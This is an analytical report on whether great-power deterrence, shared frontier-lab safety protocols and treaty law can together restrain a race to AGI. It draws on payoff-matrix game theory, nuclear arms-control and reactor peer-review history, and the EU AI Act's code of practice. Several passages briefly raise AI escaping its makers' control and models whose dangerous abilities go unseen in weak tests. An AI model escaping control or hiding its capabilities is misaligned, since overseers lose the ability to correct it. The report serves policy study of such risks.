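# Whether great-power balance, AI company safety protocols and treaty law can be combined to coordinate the development of AGI

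## The three forms of coordination and what combining them would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that could replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are trying to build it, and the US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national goal.

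Whoever builds AGI first might gain new markets, military advantage and a say over technical standards. But AGI might also escape its makers' control or help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction. Racing for the benefits makes everyone hurry, which makes accidents more likely. Abraham and colleagues describe a loop in which each developer that speeds up presses the others to do the same, so even a cautious developer may feel compelled to rush.

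Proposals for breaking the loop draw on three forms of coordination, which can be pictured as layers.

Great-power balance is restraint that arises, even without a formal agreement, because rival states can watch, match or punish one another. For example, the United States might hold back from a dangerous project because it expects China to find out and respond.

A shared safety protocol is a rule on testing, security, disclosure or pace of development that several frontier labs adopt. A single lab's policy does not count, however strict, because its competitors can ignore it.

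Treaty-based law consists of obligations that states accept in a binding agreement and carry out through their own national law. A treaty binds the states that join it, not their companies. If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used in any one training run, the cap would bind OpenAI only once American law gave it effect. American agencies and courts would then enforce it. Chinese labs would be bound through Chinese law in the same way, so each government would have to trust the other to enforce the cap on its own most prized companies.

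### Two senses of "checks and balances"

The phrase "checks and balances" causes some confusion in this debate because people use it both for rival states that can punish one another and for divided powers inside a single institution, where members hold separate votes, vetoes and functions. One can exist without the other, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) shows in arguing against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Advocates of such a programme assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over every other state. The paper replies that the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country, making a successful coup far more likely.

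On that reasoning, an American victory would end the balance between states and, at the same time, put the American constitution under severe strain. The argument depends on a premise shared by the people it criticises, that superintelligence confers a decisive advantage. If it does not, both the danger of a coup and the reason to race shrink. Either way, the balance between states is distinct from checks on power within a state, because voting rules inside one AI project do not restrain a foreign rival, and that rival's missiles do not stop a project leader from seizing power at home.

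### The 2018 Foresight meeting

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technologies, made an early attempt to consider the three forms of coordination together. In June 2018 it held a one-day strategy meeting on AGI and the great powers, timed, according to its *June Update*, around that year's Effective Altruism Global conference. In *AI Governance*, an Oxford research agenda dated August of that year, Dafoe (2018) asked what international arrangements would keep both firms and countries from racing dangerously for short-sighted advantage.

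*Artificial General Intelligence*, the white paper that Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote after the meeting, lists 51 participants. They included researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, a large group from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, AI safety organisations, security specialists and several people from the cryptocurrency world. Although the meeting was about great powers, none of the 51 is listed with a government affiliation, and the only one at an institution in China came from Hong Kong. The white paper acknowledges its authors' generally Western backgrounds.

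Duettmann and colleagues gave governments modest advice. They recommended working more closely with industry and universities, perhaps requiring AI research to meet verification standards, and preventing terrorists and criminals from using AI maliciously. They also recommended letting foreign machine-learning graduates stay longer after their doctorates, in the hope of building international research communities. Companies, they said, should signal cooperation through public statements, joint research and example. They pointed to OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. They suggested that everyone start with concrete, low-stakes problems to create precedents for harder ones. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues repeated that advice in *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*,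 after a follow-up meeting in 2019, and observed that no mechanism yet existed for Chinese and foreign actors to reduce AI risks together.

The 2018 paper's closest thing to a plan for combining layers is a sequence in which researchers and companies first settle on soft safety norms and shun anyone who breaks them. States later turn the norms into law and enforce them officially. Duettmann and colleagues had doubts about this themselves, noting that people usually respect social norms when little is at stake, but that it is unclear what happens when the stakes are high and nobody gets a second chance. They also described a separate proposal for a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the United Nations, with a global task force to monitor research, but did not work out how the norms and the treaty would fit together.

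The white paper's comparison of AGI with the nuclear and space races has held up less well, though part of it still holds. It described AGI as the hardest of the three to monitor. Nuclear weapons require distinctive materials and large sites that satellites can see, and rocket sites are also large. Dangerous AI looks much like useful civilian AI, and in 2018 nobody knew how much hardware AGI would need. The white paper also described AI development as becoming cheaper and more widespread, with distributed computing freeing developers from expensive server farms, so that even small groups might conceivably acquire what they needed.

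For frontier development, by contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defends a two-player model by citing the "immense concentration" of computing infrastructure and talent. It also mentions the roadmap to superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive announced, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which a rival could easily observe by satellite and similar means.

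Part of the 2018 worry still applies, because a satellite can show a building and its power supply but not whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman think the largest clusters would still stand out from ordinary civilian AI, but they concede that better algorithms, or training runs spread over many sites, could change this. The white paper cited an earlier Foresight report's view that hardware is relatively easy to monitor and software is not, which now looks more accurate than the white paper's own comparison.

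It also predicted that Congress, the White House and the courts would largely ignore AGI, leaving American policy to existing doctrine and the priorities of individual leaders in the executive branch. It was too pessimistic about how little attention the government would pay. Roussel and colleagues list an October 2023 executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and an American AI safety institute that followed. The prediction about individual leaders was more accurate, since one president issued the order and the next revoked it in January 2025.

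### The race as a game

A small game shows what each layer is supposed to contribute. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers are payoffs, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both showed restraint.

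Now suppose the two have agreed to restrain themselves, a racer is caught with probability *p*, and a racer who is caught loses *L*. On average, racing then yields 4 − *pL* against a restrained rival, where restraint yields 3, and 1 − *pL* against a racing rival, where restraint yields 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does if *pL* exceeds 1. If *L* is 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.25, and if *L* is below 1, racing remains the better choice even when detection is certain.

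Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. In 1961 he asked, "after detection—what?", which Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls the fundamental question about compliance. The possible consequences Iklé considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

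In the table, restoration lowers A's payoff from 4 to 1 if B discovers the cheating in time and goes back to racing, so *L* is 3 and *p* must exceed one third. If B discovers it too late to catch up, restoration does not lower A's payoff, and only penalties beyond restoration help. Arms controllers call this kind of cheating breakout, meaning a rapid move from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability before others can respond.

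The layers act on different terms:

- Great-power balance mainly supplies *L*, through retaliation by the rival state. Intelligence agencies add some *p*.
- A shared safety protocol mainly supplies *p*. Labs that run common tests and publish the results can see who is racing, but they have little to punish with beyond damage to reputation and lost business.
- Treaty-based law can supply both. Inspection rights raise *p*, and national statutes can fine a company or jail its managers. When the violator is a state, *L* falls back on whatever other states are willing to do.

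The arithmetic case for combining them is that deterrence depends on the probability of detection (*p*) multiplied by the penalty (*L*). A rival who would retaliate severely (*L* = 10) but has only a 5% chance of noticing (*p* = 0.05) produces a *pL* of 0.5. Labs with excellent mutual disclosure (*p* = 0.9) but a trivial penalty (*L* = 0.5) produce 0.45. Neither value is high enough to deter anyone, but combining the labs' detection with the rival's penalty raises *pL* to 9.

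Combining the three forms of coordination is harder in practice than this calculation suggests, for at least three reasons. First, *pL* has to exceed 1 both between states and between companies, because a government may sincerely restrain itself while one of its labs races. Second, monitoring can reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to prove compliance also tends to expose military secrets. That exposure lowers the payoff of 3 and makes an agreement less worth joining. Third, the calculation assumes that a racer is penalized even when both sides race. If only the rival can impose the penalty, and the rival is also cheating, the penalty may vanish and a joint race can then persist.

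### If both sides would rather hold back

The game changes if each side prefers joint restraint to winning alone, perhaps because it thinks that rushing to win would probably end in catastrophe. Lowering the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, with the rest of the table unchanged, represents this preference. A now does best by doing whatever it expects B to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. A has reason to restrain even without a penalty for racing, but only if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain too.

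Katzke and Futerman believe a race to superintelligence has this form. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) One side should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They infer that verification need not be close to perfect, and that a treaty might need little enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a related conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that the case for racing wrongly assumes a prisoner's dilemma, overestimates the prize, and overlooks how much one side's racing provokes the other to race.

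Which game is being played depends largely on how bad the players think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues make this precise. In their model a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe for everyone with probability 0.15, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that pauses avoids the risk. *C* is the cost of the catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win. *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. For two evenly matched states, pausing is the best reply to a rival's pause when

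*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1.

When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), that threshold is about 1.6. Below it, both states race. A second formula gives the threshold above which a state would pause even if its rival raced, which is about 8.9 with the same settings. The trust dilemma lies between the two thresholds. Doubling σ lowers them to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure of winning has less to gain from racing.

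Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are decent evidence of growing concern, but they give little indication of whether any government puts that cost at 1.6 times the value of winning or at half that value. Abraham and colleagues are less hopeful. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries have coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the risks. The two sides may also have different incentives. In one region of the Roussel model, the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

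Given that uncertainty, designing for the harsher game seems prudent. An arrangement with *pL* above 1 makes restraint the better choice in either version of the table, while reassurance alone works only if both sides prefer joint restraint.

### Four questions for any arrangement

To judge a particular arrangement, whether already in force or only proposed, one needs to know four things about it.

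1. **Who is bound?** A treaty misses companies unless national law reaches them, and a protocol misses any lab that declines to join.
2. **Who checks?** The answer determines *p*. Inspectors, rival intelligence services, outside auditors and competitors see different things, and some of them have reasons to look away.
3. **What happens to a violator?** This is Iklé's question, and it determines *L*. A penalty that nobody would actually impose counts as zero.
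4. **Which other layer does it lean on?** A protocol among labs may need a legal exemption before competitors can lawfully agree to slow down. A treaty between nuclear powers has no police force behind it and leans on the balance between them. The balance, for its part, leans on the labs' own security, because a state that can steal its rival's models has less reason to fear falling behind and less reason to bargain.

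## Nuclear weapons control: treaty inspection, superpower arms control and operators' peer review

Nuclear technology is the nearest precedent for combining treaty law, great-power balance and company safety protocols. By the late 1980s, international inspectors were checking civilian nuclear material under a treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union were limiting their missiles and monitoring each other's compliance, and the companies that ran nuclear power stations were reviewing one another's safety. These arrangements accumulated over four decades, after governments had failed to agree on something far more ambitious, and nobody designed them as a single system.

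### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how the world might control the technology. In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the consultants judged that inspection would not be enough. They instead proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, as described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The authority would own the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity with military uses, while countries kept their research and power plants. The plan in effect built a balance of power into a treaty by spreading the authority's reactors and factories across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

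The scheme relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope to make the fuel useless for bombs, but this does not work. The scheme was also lenient with violators. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, changed that. The plan he took to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946 threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and would have abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn what it wanted and then withdraw.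 Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium reserves and the state of their research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan that reversed the order of the American one. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own law. The Americans would therefore have disarmed early and then relied on Stalin's government to prosecute its own officials. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence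 and military planners.

The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe give a more specific and bleaker explanation. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal danger to Moscow. Stalin had already committed himself to a bomb, and many American officials saw little reason for restraint because they expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks; they think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity. They also think that the veto, the issue Baruch fought over most, hardly mattered, because war was the only real sanction against a great power under any voting rules.

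They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 literature review, finds that researchers mostly take warnings from the episode. It also gives some reason for hope, because within a year of Hiroshima the only country with the bomb had made it official policy to give it up on certain conditions.

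### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required much less. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons, but promised not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

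The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. They cover many countries, but unevenly. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency inspects the five nuclear-weapon states only under voluntary offers, at selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspection only of particular items and sites.

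IAEA safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. As the IAEA's safeguards glossary explains, a plant's operator divides it into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically takes a physical inventory. The operator then calculates the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is almost never exactly zero, because measurements have errors, so inspectors test whether it is larger than those errors can explain. They also check the records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

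The International Atomic Energy Agency bases the intensity of its inspections on two numbers. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. The "detection time" is how quickly the agency aims to notice that this amount is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
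| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The detection times are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The glossary passage reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* assumes that the state has already built secret workshops, practised with dummy parts and assembled everything except the nuclear core.

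The IAEA's quantity thresholds are less cautious. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the IAEA uses 8 kg for plutonium, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require inspecting about twice as often, which the chronically underfunded agency could not easily afford, so the choice of a technical threshold has become political.

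The method works even less well at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error, or more than 260 kg. At such plants they have to calculate the balance more often and rely heavily on cameras and seals.

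### Limits between the superpowers

The superpowers negotiated limits on their arsenals directly with each other, in talks that opened in 1969, and did not submit those arsenals to IAEA inspection. At first, neither let in the other's inspectors either. The agreements they signed in 1972, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Each side checked on the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

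Negotiators therefore limited silos and submarine tubes, which satellites can count, but not warheads. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. Capping AI by counting chips would probably have a similar effect, with developers shifting their effort to whatever the cap leaves out.

Satellites caught one important violation. In 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

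By then the two countries had accepted on-site inspection. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and for thirteen years American inspectors monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The other eight covered only weapons that were not deployed or had been converted or eliminated.

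Moscow accepted inspection in 1987, after Stalin had refused to consider it in 1946, partly because of Mikhail Gorbachev's politics. Nuclear parity, which did not exist in Baruch's day, had also made openness less dangerous. By 1987 both sides had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, so an inspector could learn the location of a missile base without making a disarming attack possible.

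### Operators reviewing operators

In March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the Pennsylvania operators. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

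About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks and then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The grades are not public, but the industry's chief executives see them, so a bad one is embarrassing. A bad grade is also expensive, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also makes INPO membership a condition of cover.

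The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer reviews had criticised the management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's two most senior executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO sent the board a scathing assessment.

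American plants became much more reliable. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to well under one by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this, since the regulator also tightened its rules over the same period.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review to the rest of the world, including the Soviet bloc. WANO is weaker because no global regulator or insurer backs it. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's reactors in 2011. Members agreed to more frequent reviews afterwards.

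### Where the layers met

The four questions get quite different answers across these arrangements.

| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NPT safeguards** | States without nuclear weapons; the five nuclear powers only by voluntary offer | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council | Pressure and intelligence from the great powers |
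| **Superpower limits** | The two governments | Satellites, later also each other's inspectors | The other side stops complying | Each side's ability to rearm |
| **INPO** | American plant operators | Staff from INPO and other operators | Bad grades, higher premiums, lost jobs | A regulator that can close plants |
| **WANO** | Operators worldwide | Staff from other operators | Mostly embarrassment | National regulators of uneven strength |

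The NPT depended on the superpowers from the beginning. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together, in the middle of the Cold War, because neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons. They also provided much of the enforcement. When South Korea tried to buy a French plutonium-separation plant in the 1970s, the United States threatened the two countries' security and economic ties, which inspectors could not have done, and South Korea dropped the purchase.

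Regional rivals Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programmes, now inspect each other through a joint agency alongside the IAEA, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) records.

The three layers were only partly combined, however. Operators' reviews dealt with accidents, safeguards with the diversion of civilian material, and superpower treaties with the size of arsenals. A WANO team, for example, does not look for a hidden bomb programme. Problems detected by one layer were penalised by another only through particular connections, such as INPO's link to the regulator or American pressure on an ally. Proposals for AGI would need the layers to address the same behaviour, and one layer to routinely penalise what another detects.

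### Four failures

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites about twice a year and found its records in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a large undeclared enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at a research centre they inspected. Western intelligence agencies missed most of it too. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far stronger powers. They also learned of a crash plan, begun after the invasion of Kuwait, to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections.

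In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in response. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Acceptance is voluntary. According to an IAEA text from about 2021, 136 states had a protocol in force, just over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

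In North Korea, detection succeeded but enforcement failed. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and American satellite photographs suggested that it had hidden waste sites. American intelligence strengthened the treaty's inspectors, which was the combination of great-power and treaty controls at its best. But when the agency demanded access, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Security Council only asked it to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, so other states were unwilling to impose a penalty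 large enough to stop the programme.

The limits on US and Russian nuclear forces lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, according to the newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads and the US and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each, so China has less reason to accept a cap.

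The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. A replacement for New START would take a long time even with goodwill. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, who expects "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations".

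Iran is the most troubling case for combining the layers. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the Israeli and American bombing campaign began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter.

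Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to verify this stock for about seventeen months.

Iran and Western governments disagree about who is to blame. Iran sent the IAEA a ten-page statement arguing that the attacks, and the threat of more, had made normal inspection impossible, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Iran Hardens Line Against Nuclear Monitoring* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes that fighting that began on 28 February 2026 hit nuclear sites again, which gives Iran's argument some support. Western governments reply that the IAEA itself says no technical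 obstacle prevents access.

In September the agency's board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China, which both have vetoes on the Council, voted against, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

In Iran, the chance of detection, *p*, depended on the penalty, *L*, although the simple arithmetic for combining layers treats them as independent. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, about as severe a penalty as possible short of invasion. It also ended the inspection access that would have shown what was left.

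### How far the analogy carries

Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a 2025 article on AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials, unevenly spread around the world. Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent to these materials. Each chip is a single object that can carry a serial number, so an inventory of chips avoids the measurement error that occurs when a plant accounts for its plutonium.

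A given number of chips does not correspond to a fixed level of danger. Physics sets how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's main quantities have not changed since 1980. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given AI capability needs. If the requirement halved every year, a threshold that was right when a treaty was signed would be 32 times too high five years later. A trained model is also a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so an auditor would find nothing missing.

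Zaidi and Dafoe also emphasise that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI. A government that signed an arms treaty mostly promised to restrain its own forces and laboratories, but an AI treaty would require it to restrain companies with shareholders, customers and lobbyists. Zaidi and Dafoe add that control is easier where dangerous uses can be cleanly separated from productive ones. AI companies, however, sell the same general-purpose models that a treaty would try to limit.

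Competition also weakens the comparison with INPO. When INPO began, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by helping a neighbour run its reactor safely. It had a strong reason to help, because another meltdown anywhere might have closed the whole industry. AI companies share that risk to some extent, but they compete for customers, and what one lab learns about training a model safely may help a rival sell a better one. A lab version of INPO would also need something like the regulator and the insurer. The Peach Bottom case suggests that without them, labs might ignore its reviewers' correct warnings for years.

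Nuclear institutions learned slowly, and mostly from disasters. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. INPO, WANO and WANO's later reforms each followed an accident that the industry survived. AI developers, by contrast, release new models within months of each other. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments may have to act on a future technology before its danger has been visibly demonstrated. They also think the accident risks of AI are harder to see and manage than those of bombs and reactors.

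The largest difference may be how much a country stands to gain by cheating. To deter cheating, *pL* has to exceed *g*, the gain from successful cheating, which was 1 in the earlier payoff table. Between the superpowers, *g* was small. A country that hid 100 warheads above New START's limit of 1,550 would have had about 6% more than the treaty allowed, and its rival's submarines could still have destroyed that country. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind.

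North Korea gained a great deal from acquiring its first bomb and accepted decades of isolation in exchange. If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, cheating on an AGI agreement looks more like North Korea's choice than like hiding a few more missiles under New START. Modest penalties would not deter such cheating, and Iran's case suggests that severe penalties can leave inspectors unable to see what a state is doing.

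## European law on frontier AI and the first AI treaty

American nuclear operators took one another's safety reviews seriously partly because a regulator could shut their plants. When frontier labs made common safety promises in 2024, no regulator had comparable power over them. The European Union (EU) has now turned much of what they promised into law, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the labs and take their models off its market.

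### From the Seoul commitments to the AI Act

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

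In their safety frameworks, AI companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed them. By early 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted twelve published frameworks, none from a Chinese lab. Companies in any country that published no framework risked only embarrassment.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is a general law that covers everything from chatbots to software that grades exams. One part of it concerns "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for the main training run is

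operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters on any one token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. It therefore needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although it performed about as well as much more expensive American models.

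Because of cases like this, a model above the threshold is only presumed to be dangerous enough to count, and its company can argue that it is not. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, though the EU's member governments and the European Parliament can object.

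A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Its main duties are then to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks.

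### What the code of practice asks of a lab

The Act states these duties in a few lines. A voluntary code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, gives the detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and campaigners. A company can show that it complies with the Act by relying on the code or by other means. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is for frontier models and closely follows the Seoul commitments.

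A signatory first writes a safety framework, as companies agreed to do at Seoul, but now has to give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains which levels the company would accept and why. The company must also estimate when its models will reach levels they have not yet reached.

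Before releasing a model, the company tests it for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Its testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company shows that it is as safe as one already assessed, or cannot find anyone qualified. The company sends the AI Office a "model report" with the results and its reasons for believing the remaining risk is acceptable. It should not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

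After release, the deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

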